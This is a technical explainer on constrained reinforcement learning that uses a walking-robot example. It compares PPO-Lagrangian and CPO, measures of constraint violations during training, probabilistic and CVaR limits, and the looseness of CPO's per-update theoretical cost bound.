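# Constraint Violations During Training with Lagrangian and Trust-Region Constrained Policy Optimization

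## Constrained reinforcement learning and what counts as a violation during training

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which represents harm or danger. The program must then earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost below a fixed limit. Many of the motivating cases come from robotics, because a robot that learns by trial and error can damage itself or hurt somebody before it has learned anything useful.

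Two of the best-known methods are PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training. CPO changes the robot's behavior in small steps and tries to keep the predicted cost within the limit at each step. Both methods produce hundreds or thousands of intermediate versions of the behavior, which the robot has to carry out to gather data. The final version may stay within the limit even though many earlier ones exceeded it. How much that matters depends on how many violations occur, which depends on what counts as a violation.

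### A walking robot as a constrained problem

A small four-legged robot must learn to walk across a room without falling. Many times a second, it measures its joint angles, speed and body tilt, which together make up the state, and sends its motors a command, the action. The policy, π, assigns probabilities to actions in each state. Here it is a neural network whose parameters change during training. An episode is one attempt at walking, from a standing start until the robot falls or time runs out. After each action the robot receives a reward, such as the distance it just covered, and the return is the sum of these rewards.

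Theory usually discounts the return by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) defines the objective J(π) as the expected discounted return. The value function gives the expected return from a given state, which is high when the robot is upright and moving and low when it has begun to tip. An action's advantage is the expected return after taking that action minus the value of the state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

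A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function and a cost limit d. Let the cost be 1 on every step in which the robot's body touches the floor or tilts past a safe angle, and 0 on every other step. J_C(π) is the expected total cost, defined in the same way as J(π), and the problem becomes:

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Experimenters generally report costs without the discount. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), which introduced the Safety Gym suite of simulated robots, sums undiscounted costs over each episode. So does *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark with a default limit of 25. An undiscounted sum suits a robot because a fall late in an episode does as much damage as an early one. At γ = 0.99, a fall 500 steps in would count for less than a hundredth as much as a fall at the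 start. With d = 25 and no discount, the walking robot may spend an average of up to 25 steps per episode in an unsafe posture.

The rule for ending an episode also affects the total. In CRAX, if a legged agent can lose its balance, the episode ends as soon as its torso leaves a healthy range of heights or angles. A robot that falls at step 50 has little time to accumulate cost, so a policy that falls immediately can have a low total cost unless falling itself adds to it. One CRAX task, in which the agent has to step around hazards on a path, does add a cost for falling.

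### The final policy, every policy, every step

The CMDP formulation constrains only the policy that solves the optimization problem. That may be enough for an engineer who trains in simulation and copies only the finished policy onto a robot. But Ray and colleagues point out that the framework "does not, by itself" describe how to explore safely or how to judge whether exploration was safe.

When training takes place on the robot itself, the policies used during training should also satisfy the constraint. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, consider the sequence of policies π₀, π₁, …, π_k produced by training and ideally require J_C(π_m) ≤ d for every one. A transient violation occurs when any policy in the sequence exceeds the limit, even if the final policy satisfies it. Achiam and colleagues designed CPO with this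 requirement in mind and offer guarantees of near-satisfaction at each iteration. However, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, judge that Lagrangian methods, CPO and several related methods generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. On a CRAX task in which a simulated humanoid must walk below a speed limit, three of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked exceeded the cost limit during training but satisfied it at the end.

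Both requirements still allow falls. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a policy that averages 24 unsafe steps per episode meets a limit of 25. Forbidding unsafe steps altogether requires a different constraint, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) formulates as a requirement that the cost at every step stay below its threshold with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers problems where this kind of constraint must also hold during training, and cites planetary exploration and healthcare as settings where that would be desirable.

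What a constraint limits and when it applies are separate choices that are often confused. CPO limits only an average, but is designed to do so at every update. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) instead sets a limit for each step, so that excess cost at one step cannot be offset by lower cost at another, but it permits violations while the agent explores and bounds only their total size. Mestres and colleagues use a constraint that falls between an average and a per-step limit. It can cap the probability that the robot leaves a safe set at any time in an episode, which for the walking robot would mean the chance of falling at all.

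### Two ways to enforce the limit

Lagrangian methods fold the cost into the objective. The policy maximizes J(π) − λJ_C(π), where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of a unit of cost, and after each batch of episodes the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d))

With a step size K of 0.01 and a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, a batch that averages 45 raises λ by 0.2, and one that averages 5 lowers it by 0.2, though never below zero. The literature often calls these methods primal-dual because they update the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) side by side. λ responds to unsafe steps that the robot has already taken, and it can oscillate around the value it should settle at.

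Implementations commonly divide the objective by 1 + λ. Stooke and colleagues do this because a large λ would otherwise produce an oversized change to the policy. The division turns the objective into a weighted average. At λ = 1 reward and cost count equally, and at λ = 9 cost has nine tenths of the weight. The user must still choose a starting value and a step size for λ. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the widely used OmniSafe code library, large values for these settings tend to reduce reward and small ones tend to allow violations.

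PPO-Lagrangian applies this scheme to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares the probability of an action under the new policy with its probability under the old one. PPO clips this ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, typically with ε = 0.2 (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*). Once the new policy has made a good action 1.2 times as likely, making it more likely still does not improve the objective. Changes that make the objective worse still count in full, which is why *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the clipped objective as a pessimistic bound. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no restraint on the update, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

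Clipping discourages large policy changes, but a small change can still push the policy over the cost limit. Implementations called PPO-Lagrangian also differ in what they clip. Stooke and colleagues clip both the reward and cost terms, while the code in OmniSafe's documentation leaves the ratio in the cost term unclipped. Results reported for "PPO-Lagrangian" in two papers may therefore come from somewhat different algorithms.

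Trust-region methods explicitly limit how much each update changes the policy, usually in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, taken over outcomes drawn from one of the two, and is zero when the distributions are identical. If the old policy leads with each foot with probability 0.5, and the new one leads with the left foot with probability 0.6 and the right with probability 0.4, the divergence between them is about 0.02. Schulman and colleagues found a similar value after the first PPO update on a simulated one-legged hopper.

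At every update, CPO looks for the policy with the best estimated reward among those whose predicted cost is within d and whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. It also recalculates the penalty on cost from scratch each time, whereas a Lagrangian method carries λ over from one update to the next. Achiam and colleagues regard this as the crucial difference, because carrying λ over guarantees that the policy meets the constraint only at convergence. CPO's predicted cost can also be wrong, and they derive a bound on the error. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) lists penalty methods as a further group, in which the designer adds a cost penalty to the reward objective and must tune its strength carefully.

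PPO and CPO are on-policy algorithms, which learn only from episodes that the current policy has just produced, so each new policy needs new episodes. Off-policy algorithms also learn from stored data that earlier policies gathered. For their off-policy Lagrangian method, Tomilin and colleagues kept the latest million steps in memory and used each step about 16 times on average. Reusing data can save a physical robot many hours of walking, but some of the data describes behavior the robot no longer shows.

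### Counting violations

The plainest measure is the raw count: how many unsafe steps, or how many falls, occurred between the start of training and the end. Dividing the total cost by the total number of steps gives the cost rate, which Ray and colleagues recommend. Cumulative excess cost looks only at breaches of the limit. For each training iteration k it takes the amount by which the expected cost exceeds d, counts iterations below the limit as zero, and adds up the results:

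cumulative excess cost = Σₖ max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d)

Stooke and colleagues use this sum as their figure of merit. Theoretical papers call it the cost regret, the strong regret or the strong violation.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the walking robot goes through two training runs of five iterations each. Each iteration has ten episodes of 1,000 steps. The iteration columns give the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

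| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Unsafe steps in all | Cost rate | Cumulative excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 1,200 | 0.024 | 0 |
| Run B | 5 | 45 | 35 | 5 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.020 | 30 |

Both final policies meet the limit. Run B has fewer unsafe steps and a lower cost rate, but only run B exceeded the limit, by 20 in the second iteration and by 10 in the third. Run B was gentler on the motors if every unsafe step causes the same small amount of wear, but run A was gentler if the limit marks the point at which wear outpaces repair. Ray and colleagues lean toward the first view. They argue that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk, so a measure should also include costs below the limit. They concede that a run with wild swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one. To test whether the average training episode met the limit, they multiply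 the cost rate by the episode length. This gives 20 for run B, which is under the limit of 25, although two of its five policies exceeded it.

The raw count of unsafe steps can also change while the cost rate stays the same. If the robot walks fifteen episodes per iteration in run B instead of ten, with the same averages, the cost rate stays at 0.020 and the cumulative excess cost at 30, but the number of unsafe steps rises to 1,500, above run A's total. The cost of repairing the robot depends on this count. The amount of data an algorithm needs therefore affects safety, because at an equal cost rate, a run with a tenth of the steps does a tenth of the harm.

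A fourth quantity, the sum of signed differences from the limit, often goes by the same name as cumulative excess cost but can hide violations completely. Run B scores −20 + 20 + 10 − 20 − 15 = −25, as if it had stayed well within the limit. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this effect "error cancellations". In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) give the extreme case of an algorithm that alternates between unsafe and overly cautious policies and ends with a total of zero despite being unsafe in every second episode. They point out that driving very carefully in the next episode does not undo a crash into a wall. The signed version remains in use. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) reports a "cumulative violation" that sums the differences first and then replaces a negative total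 with zero, which would give run B a violation of zero.

Tomilin and colleagues average the excess over training and divide it by the limit. For run B, this gives 30 / (5 × 25) = 0.24, or about a quarter of the limit. Belouadah and colleagues record how often a run violates the constraint, which for run B is two iterations out of five. This frequency ignores the size of the excess, so it would be the same if run B had reached 450 unsafe steps in its second iteration instead of 45.

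All of these figures are estimated from a finite number of episodes, and cumulative excess cost is especially sensitive to sampling error near the limit. Suppose the true expected cost in run A is 24 throughout, but each batch of ten episodes averages either 21 or 27, with equal chance. A low batch adds 0 to the excess and a high batch adds 2, so the measured excess over five iterations averages 5, although the true value is 0. A small positive figure is therefore weak evidence that any policy in the run broke the limit, unless each estimate is based on many episodes.

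## What an expected cost limit permits on a physical robot

Even if the cost estimates had no error and every policy tried during training met the limit exactly, the robot would still spend time in unsafe postures, because the limit allows some unsafe steps. A limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode is still in use. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) applies a limit of 25 to a simulated racing task, and several methods exceed it. For the walking robot, ten million training steps make 10,000 episodes, so this limit allows 250,000 unsafe steps. At 50 steps a second, the whole run takes about 56 hours of robot time, of which about 83 minutes are unsafe.

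The limit does not control how those 83 minutes are distributed across episodes. The robot may scrape the floor for half a second in every attempt, or it may walk perfectly in 39 attempts and thrash about for the full 20 seconds of the fortieth. Both policies average 25 unsafe steps per episode. If the cost counts falls instead of steps, a seemingly strict limit of 0.05 falls per episode still permits 100 falls in 2,000 episodes.

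An expected cost limit allows cost to vary between episodes, and this happens in trained policies. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained controllers to balance a simulated double pendulum from varying starting positions, using CPO and a Lagrangian version of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the method that CPO extends. The controllers from both methods met the limit on average, but the cost of a single episode varied widely because they favored the task from some starting positions and safety from others.

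Discounting at γ = 0.99 can hide a long run of unsafe steps late in an episode, because a failure at step 500 has a weight of only about 0.007. If 2.5% of steps are unsafe, at a steady rate, the discounted total is 0.025 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.5. Kim and Oh (2022) use this conversion to set their limits in *TRC*. A robot that is safe for 500 steps and unsafe for the next 500 has a discounted cost of about 0.65, roughly a quarter of the 2.5 limit, although it has twenty times as many unsafe steps as an undiscounted limit of 25 would allow.

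### From expected cost to the probability of failure

If one bad fall can wreck the robot, it is natural to cap the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out that an expected-cost limit allows violations in every episode as long as they are small enough, and say it is often unsuitable where safety is critical.

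An expected-cost limit can nevertheless imply a cap on the failure probability. Let U_t be 1 if the robot is unsafe at step t and 0 otherwise. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1, so:

P(unsafe at least once) ≤ Σₜ P(U_t = 1) = E[Σₜ U_t]

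The right-hand side is the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping it below δ therefore keeps the failure probability below δ. To ensure that at most 5% of episodes contain an unsafe step, the limit would have to be 0.05, which is 500 times stricter than 25. With a limit of 25, the inequality only guarantees a probability of at most 25, which holds for any policy.

Mestres and colleagues spread this condition over the steps of an episode when they train a humanoid and a drone in simulation with an algorithm based on the robust safe gradient flow. In an episode of N steps, an unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/N, a safe step has a cost of −δ/N, and the expected total must not exceed zero. Their humanoid makes 50 decisions a second for 10 seconds, so N is 500, and δ is 0.1. Each safe step therefore lowers the total by 0.0002, and it takes about ten episodes of safe steps to offset one unsafe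 step. In practice, they smooth the cost so that safe steps lower the total by less as the robot nears the edge of the safe set.

A policy can meet the cap on failure probability and still exceed the expected cost limit, because expected cost counts every unsafe step while the probability counts each unsafe episode once. Suppose the robot falls in one episode out of ten and lies on the floor for 100 steps. Its failure probability is 10%, which a cap of 0.1 allows. Its expected cost is 10, a hundred times the limit that the union bound requires. Enforcing the cap through expected cost would rule out this policy and the reward it earns. Chen and colleagues bound the lost reward by roughly λδ for a flexible enough class of policies, where λ is the optimal multiplier for the expected-cost problem. The loss can be large when the constraint is hard to satisfy, because λ is then large.

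A looser condition errs in the opposite direction. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the cap on failures with a requirement on the average share of time that the robot spends in the safe set. Every policy that meets the cap also meets this requirement, but so do many others. A limit of 25 in 1,000 requires 97.5% safe time. A robot can meet that by having trouble in only 2.5% of its episodes, or by scraping the floor for 2.5% of the time in every episode.

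If an episode ends at the first unsafe step, its expected cost equals the probability of failure, because the total cost is either 0 or 1. A limit of 0.05 falls per episode then caps the probability of a fall at 5%, which still permits an average of 100 falls in 2,000 episodes. For a 95% chance of no falls in 2,000 episodes, the probability of a fall in each episode would have to be about 1 in 39,000, assuming the episodes are independent and equally risky.

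Discounting weakens the derivation, because a late unsafe step adds little to the discounted sum but counts in full toward the probability of failure. Mestres and colleagues show that the guaranteed cap grows from δ to κδ, where

κ = (1/N) Σₖ γ⁻ᵏ, with k running from 0 to N − 1

Training uses γ = 0.99. For the humanoid's 500-step episodes, κ is about 30, so a cap of 0.1 gives a probability bound of 3. For the drone's 1,000-step episodes, κ is about 2,290, and a cap of 0.05 gives a bound of roughly 115. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at these settings. Dividing the per-step credit by κ would restore the guarantee but make the constraint much tighter. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees are loose compared with the safety observed. It keeps the discounted sum because that worked better in practice and because constraining the probability directly tended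 to stall learning, possibly because the signal was too infrequent.

### Damage that adds up and damage that does not

An additive cost suits harm that accumulates with use, such as energy consumption. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot with a limited battery, where the cost of each step is half the squared size of the motor command. The sum of these costs measures how much of the battery the robot has drained, regardless of which steps drained it.

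Wear on gears also adds up, but it carries over from one episode to the next, so the limit should depend on the length of training. If a gearbox tolerates 100,000 hard impacts and training takes 10,000 episodes, the limit should be at most 10 impacts per episode. A summed cost represents heat less well because a motor cools between bursts of effort. It may overheat after 25 high-torque steps in a row but not if the same 25 are spread over an episode.

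*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) makes a similar distinction. A program can enforce a resource budget exactly by removing every action that would use more than the remaining budget, provided that doing nothing uses none of it. Removing these actions does not rule out collisions or unsafe temperatures, because those depend on random future events.

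Averaging costs over episodes is unsuitable for harms like a broken gearbox or an injured person, since 39 uneventful episodes do not repair the damage done in the fortieth. Conventional reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues note that this assumption fails in many applications because an agent cannot recover on its own after a catastrophic action. The problem does not appear in simulation because the simulator resets the robot after each episode.

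The designer can try to express such a failure as a very high cost. In an experiment with a wheeled Jackal robot, Kim and Oh end the episode when the robot touches an obstacle and add a cost equal to the number of steps remaining, so an early crash no longer keeps the total low. But if a crash at the start of a 1,000-step episode costs 1,000, a limit of 25 still permits such a crash in one of every forty episodes. In general, a limit of d permits a failure of cost M in a fraction d/M of episodes. Holding failures to 1 in 39,000 episodes with a limit of 25 would require a cost of nearly a million per failure.

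### Limiting the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. Kim and Oh limit this quantity in place of the overall average, with α = 0.125, or the worst eighth. The difference shows up in three policies that all meet an expected-cost limit of 25 exactly:

| Policy | Expected cost | Episodes with any unsafe step | CVaR (worst eighth) |
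|---|---|---|---|
| 25 unsafe steps in every episode | 25 | 100% | 25 |
| 50 unsafe steps in every second episode | 25 | 50% | 50 |
| 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of 40 | 25 | 2.5% | 200 |

A CVaR limit of 25 would admit only the steady policy, which has the highest failure probability of the three. CVaR is therefore the better measure if the robot can tolerate a few unsafe steps but not a long run of them, and the wrong one if the first unsafe step does the damage. Even with a CVaR limit of 25, a wholly unsafe episode can still occur once in 320 episodes, compared with once in 40 under an expected cost limit of 25.

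A smaller α gives more protection but leaves fewer episodes to learn from. At α = 0.02, only two episodes in a batch of 100 count toward the CVaR estimate. Kim and Oh avoid this by assuming that an episode's total cost follows a normal distribution, so that CVaR depends only on the mean and standard deviation. At α = 0.125, CVaR is then the mean plus about 1.65 standard deviations. The assumption is least reliable for rare disasters. For the policy with one wholly unsafe episode in forty, the true CVaR at α = 0.025 is 1,000, but the formula gives about 390. Tangri and Calliess measured a larger error on their battery task, where a normal distribution would have understated the probability of exceeding the limit by a factor of about two million.

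Kim and Oh trained policies for the Jackal in simulation and then ran each for ten episodes on the real robot without further training. Their CVaR method had no collisions, while CPO had four. Ten episodes without a collision are weak evidence, since a robot that crashes in a quarter of its episodes would still complete ten without crashing about one time in eighteen. CPO's average violation rate on the real robot was 0.276, although the loosest limit they tried for it was 0.025. Its collisions may therefore have come more from the move from simulation to reality than from constraining an average. Worst-case soft actor-critic, another CVaR method, also had no collisions but earned a reward of −0.6, compared with 12.5 for Kim and Oh's method.

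Tangri and Calliess limit the probability that an episode's total cost C exceeds a threshold ℓ, and they do so without assuming a normal distribution. Cantelli's inequality bounds this probability for any distribution with mean μ below ℓ and standard deviation σ:

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

For the right-hand side to be at most 2%, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. If the walking robot's number of unsafe steps has a standard deviation of 2, a threshold of 25 requires an average of 11 or less. If the number were normally distributed, an average of about 21 would be enough. The bound requires a larger margin because it must hold for any distribution.

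Their method, Canary, builds this bound into CPO's update. On the battery task, with a threshold of 150 and an allowed violation probability of 2%, Canary exceeded the threshold in 0.2% of episodes, averaged over the second half of training, and all 30 training runs met the 2% target. No CPO run met it. CPO counted the episodes that exceeded the threshold instead of using the bound, and its violation rate settled at 3%. Canary's reward was 81 and CPO's was 203. On a navigation task, 87% of runs met the target with Canary and 87% with a CVaR version of CPO, which earned a somewhat higher reward.

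These figures leave out the first half of training, when a robot is likely to be clumsiest. Every run on both tasks ended with a policy that failed the Cantelli constraint but generally met the 2% target, because the inequality is conservative. Canary's estimates also stay stable at strict thresholds only if the share of episodes with any cost exceeds the allowed violation probability, here 2%. Battery drain meets this condition because it adds cost at every step, but falls may not, since a robot that has learned to walk may fall in fewer than 2% of episodes.

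### Carrying the remaining allowance in the state

A standard policy's inputs include joint angles and body tilt but not the number of unsafe steps already taken. Sootla and colleagues add the remaining allowance to the state. In its undiscounted form, the allowance z starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. Once z drops below zero, a fixed penalty replaces the usual reward on every later step. The walking robot can then learn to take more risk when 20 unsafe steps remain than when two remain.

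The aim is to keep every episode within the allowance with probability 1, which would exclude the wholly unsafe fortieth episode. Sootla and colleagues prove that an optimal policy does this if the penalty is infinite and some policy can avoid it. In practice the penalty is finite. On a pendulum task, all test episodes still stayed within the allowance, while some exceeded it under CPO and the Lagrangian methods. On the more complex Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes went over and average reward was lower. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the allowance, but some reappeared at 10,000 or more, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that a probability-1 constraint can be problematic for dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation of value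 that many learning methods rely on.

Because the allowance is an input, one policy can be used with several limits. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with starting allowances drawn at random between 5 and 100, and it satisfied limits of 40 and 80 better than a policy trained only at 60. The method enlarges the state space, which may require more training data, and its constraint can be too restrictive for some applications. A follow-up method, SIMMER, also schedules the budget, according to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

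Later work uses the remaining budget to judge individual states and actions. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) defines a separate set of safe states for each remaining budget, so a narrow ledge might be acceptable with 20 unsafe steps left but not with two. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left to set a threshold for the next action. With 25 unsafe steps allowed over 1,000 steps, the threshold starts at 0.025. If the robot takes 20 of those unsafe steps in the first half of the episode, the threshold falls to 0.01.

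A policy that never exceeded its allowance could still use all of it in every episode, which over ten million steps comes to the same 250,000 unsafe steps. Sootla and colleagues also state that Sauté RL does not address violations during training. The policy learns to stay within its allowance from a penalty that it receives only after exceeding the allowance in an episode.

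## What theory guarantees for each trust-region update

The calculations so far assumed that every policy tried in training meets the cost limit exactly. CPO comes closer than PPO-Lagrangian to a proof of this, because Achiam and colleagues derived an upper bound on the expected cost of the policy that each update produces. An update has to choose the new policy before the robot runs it, since running it to measure its cost could be unsafe. CPO therefore predicts the new policy's cost from the old policy's episodes, and the bound depends on how large the prediction error can be.

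### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

The prediction uses the cost advantage, A_C(s, a), which is the extra future cost of taking action a once in state s before returning to the old policy. It also uses the share of time that a policy spends in each state, with later steps discounted:

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

A 2002 result by Sham Kakade and John Langford gives the exact difference in expected cost between two policies:

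J_C(π_new) − J_C(π_old) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_C(s, a)], with s drawn from ρ_new and a from π_new

At γ = 0.99, if the new policy's actions have an average cost advantage of 0.01, its expected cost is higher by 1.

CPO cannot evaluate this expression because it has no states from the new policy, so it draws states from ρ_old and leaves the rest of the expression unchanged. The recorded actions also come from the old policy, but CPO can correct for this by weighting each one by the probability ratio that PPO uses. Achiam and colleagues call the resulting estimate a surrogate. It equals the true cost at the old policy and has the same slope there, so halving a small step cuts the error to about a quarter.

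The surrogate becomes inaccurate when small changes compound. Suppose the new policy leans the robot slightly further forward at every step. The cost advantage is calculated as if the old policy took over after one extra lean and straightened the robot up, which would make the lean harmless. But the new policy leans the robot again at the next step, and the robot soon reaches tilts that rarely appear in the old data.

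To bound the error, let ε be the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any single state:

ε = maxₛ |E[A_C(s, a)]|, with a drawn from π_new

The error is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the total absolute difference between ρ_new and ρ_old. Achiam and colleagues prove that this difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance between the two policies. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, so it is 0.1 for the robot whose choice of leading foot shifts to a 60–40 split. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance never exceeds √(KL/2), which is also about 0.1 in this example. When the KL divergence averages at most δ, multiplying the factors shows that the error is at most √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

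The update itself, with states from ρ_old and actions from the new policy, is:

maximize E[A(s, a)] subject to J_C(π_old) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_C(s, a)] ≤ d and average KL ≤ δ

The predicted cost is at most d, and the true cost exceeds the prediction by at most the error above, so:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

The permitted excess does not grow from one update to the next, because each update measures J_C(π_old) afresh.

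### How high the ceiling is

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the upper bound on discounted cost is about d + 1,400ε. If each unsafe step has cost 1 and each safe step has cost 0, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which is the total for a robot that is unsafe on every step. When d is small, the bound exceeds 100 unless ε is below about 0.07, and a bound above 100 is satisfied by every policy. The table repeats the calculation for other settings, again taking d as small.

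| γ | δ | Ceiling | Highest possible cost | Informative only if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | d + 12.7ε | 10 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | d + 140ε | 100 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | d + 1,400ε | 100 | 0.07 |
| 0.995 | 0.01 | d + 5,600ε | 200 | 0.04 |

The last row has the settings that Achiam and colleagues used in their own experiments.

An ε of 0.07 is small for a robot that can fall. A fall followed by 100 steps on the floor adds about 63 to the discounted cost. If the new policy's action in one precarious posture raises the chance of such a fall by 0.2 percentage points, ε is at least 0.13 and the ceiling is almost 180 above the limit. The trust region does not prevent this, because it restricts the average KL divergence, while ε is a maximum over all states. A posture that occurs in one step out of a thousand can have a KL divergence of 5 and add only 0.005 to the average.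 Nobody can measure ε on a robot, because the maximum includes states the robot has not visited.

At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the trust region does not tighten the guarantee. The total absolute difference between two probability distributions is at most 2, so the error cannot exceed 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε, however far the policy moves. The formula gives a looser bound of 1,400ε. The KL constraint improves on 200ε only when δ is below about 0.0002.

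The bounds are weak mostly because of the factor (1 − γ)². *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) points out that trust-region bounds on reward degenerate as γ approaches 1, although the methods perform best in experiments when γ is close to 1. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) shows that the guarantee becomes trivial in that limit and derives a separate one for long-run average reward. The cost bound has the same form. It also applies only to discounted cost, so even a low bound would do little to rule out unsafe steps late in a long episode.

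Achiam and colleagues give an update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first one is. It adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost and requires the sum to stay below d. This forces the steps to be very small. If the walking robot's discounted cost is 1 below the limit, ε is 0.07 and the predicted cost does not change, the KL divergence can be at most about one millionth, compared with 0.01 in CPO. Achiam and colleagues judged such steps too small to be practical, so CPO leaves out the worst-case error and relies on the trust region. *ProSh* (2025) notes that methods of this type give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training.

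Most updates probably come nowhere near the worst case. The surrogate has the right slope at the current policy, so its error shrinks quickly as steps get smaller. This is a reason to expect small violations in typical updates, but it doesn't guarantee that every violation will be small.

### What the working algorithm adds and loses

A policy network has thousands of parameters or more, and solving the update exactly is impractical. CPO solves a simpler problem for the parameter change x:

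maximize gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, c is the current excess J_C(π_old) − d, and the matrix H describes how fast the KL divergence grows in each direction. CPO approximates the cost as linear in x, so if the true cost curves upward, a step that exactly meets the limit under this approximation will actually exceed it. CPO also approximates the KL divergence as quadratic, so the policy may move further than δ allows. Inverting H would take a lot of computation, so CPO approximates the result with the conjugate gradient method, which adds another error to the step.

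All of these quantities are estimated from a finite batch of episodes. Suppose the robot's true average is 28 unsafe steps per episode, the limit is 25, and the batch averages 22. CPO then allows an increase of three unsafe steps per episode and may choose a policy whose true average is 31, even if it predicts the change perfectly. Tangri and Calliess note that neither CPO's bound nor their own accounts for such estimation errors.

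CPO estimates cost advantages with a cost critic, and a poor setting for the estimator can lead to unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues used a method that blends observed costs with the critic's predictions, controlled by a parameter between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1, which relies fully on observed costs, made the cost gradients for the ant and humanoid robots far too large, and CPO took unsafe steps. They tried three values and chose 0.5, though 0.92 worked nearly as well. The search used only computing time in simulation, but on a physical robot the runs with the bad value would have involved real unsafe steps.

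A line search catches some of the approximation errors. In OmniSafe's (2023) CPO code, the search tries up to 20 step lengths, each 0.8 times the one before. It accepts a step only if the measured KL divergence is within δ and the surrogate cost rises by no more than the remaining margin below the limit. If the old policy already exceeds the limit, the surrogate cost must not rise at all. Because the search computes the surrogate on the old episodes, it cannot detect the compounding bias or an unlucky batch. If no step passes, the algorithm keeps the old policy and collects another batch with it, even if that policy violates the limit.

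The published code also omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) here, so it compares an average change per step with the room left for a whole episode. At γ = 0.99, an update that should, in theory, add 5 to the total cost is counted as adding 0.05, so it can pass when the room left is only 1.

When the current policy exceeds the cost limit d, there may be no step inside the trust region that brings the predicted cost back to d. The largest possible predicted reduction is √(2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b). If the excess is greater than this, CPO takes the step that lowers predicted cost the most, regardless of reward. The theorem's upper bound on cost does not apply to this recovery step because it covers only solutions of the full update.

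Recovery can also take several updates. Suppose the robot averages 45 unsafe steps against a limit of 25, and one update can remove at most 4. Even if every prediction is exact, reaching the limit takes at least five updates, with averages of 41, 37, 33, 29 and 25. The five policies above the limit, including the first, exceed it by a total of 20 + 16 + 12 + 8 + 4 = 60 unsafe steps. A smaller trust region makes each prediction more reliable but makes recovery take more updates.

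Training may begin with a policy that violates the constraint. Nothing ensures that a randomly initialized walking policy meets a limit on falls, and the theory does not supply an initial policy that does. If the first policy is unsafe, the robot has to run it for a full batch before CPO can make any correction.

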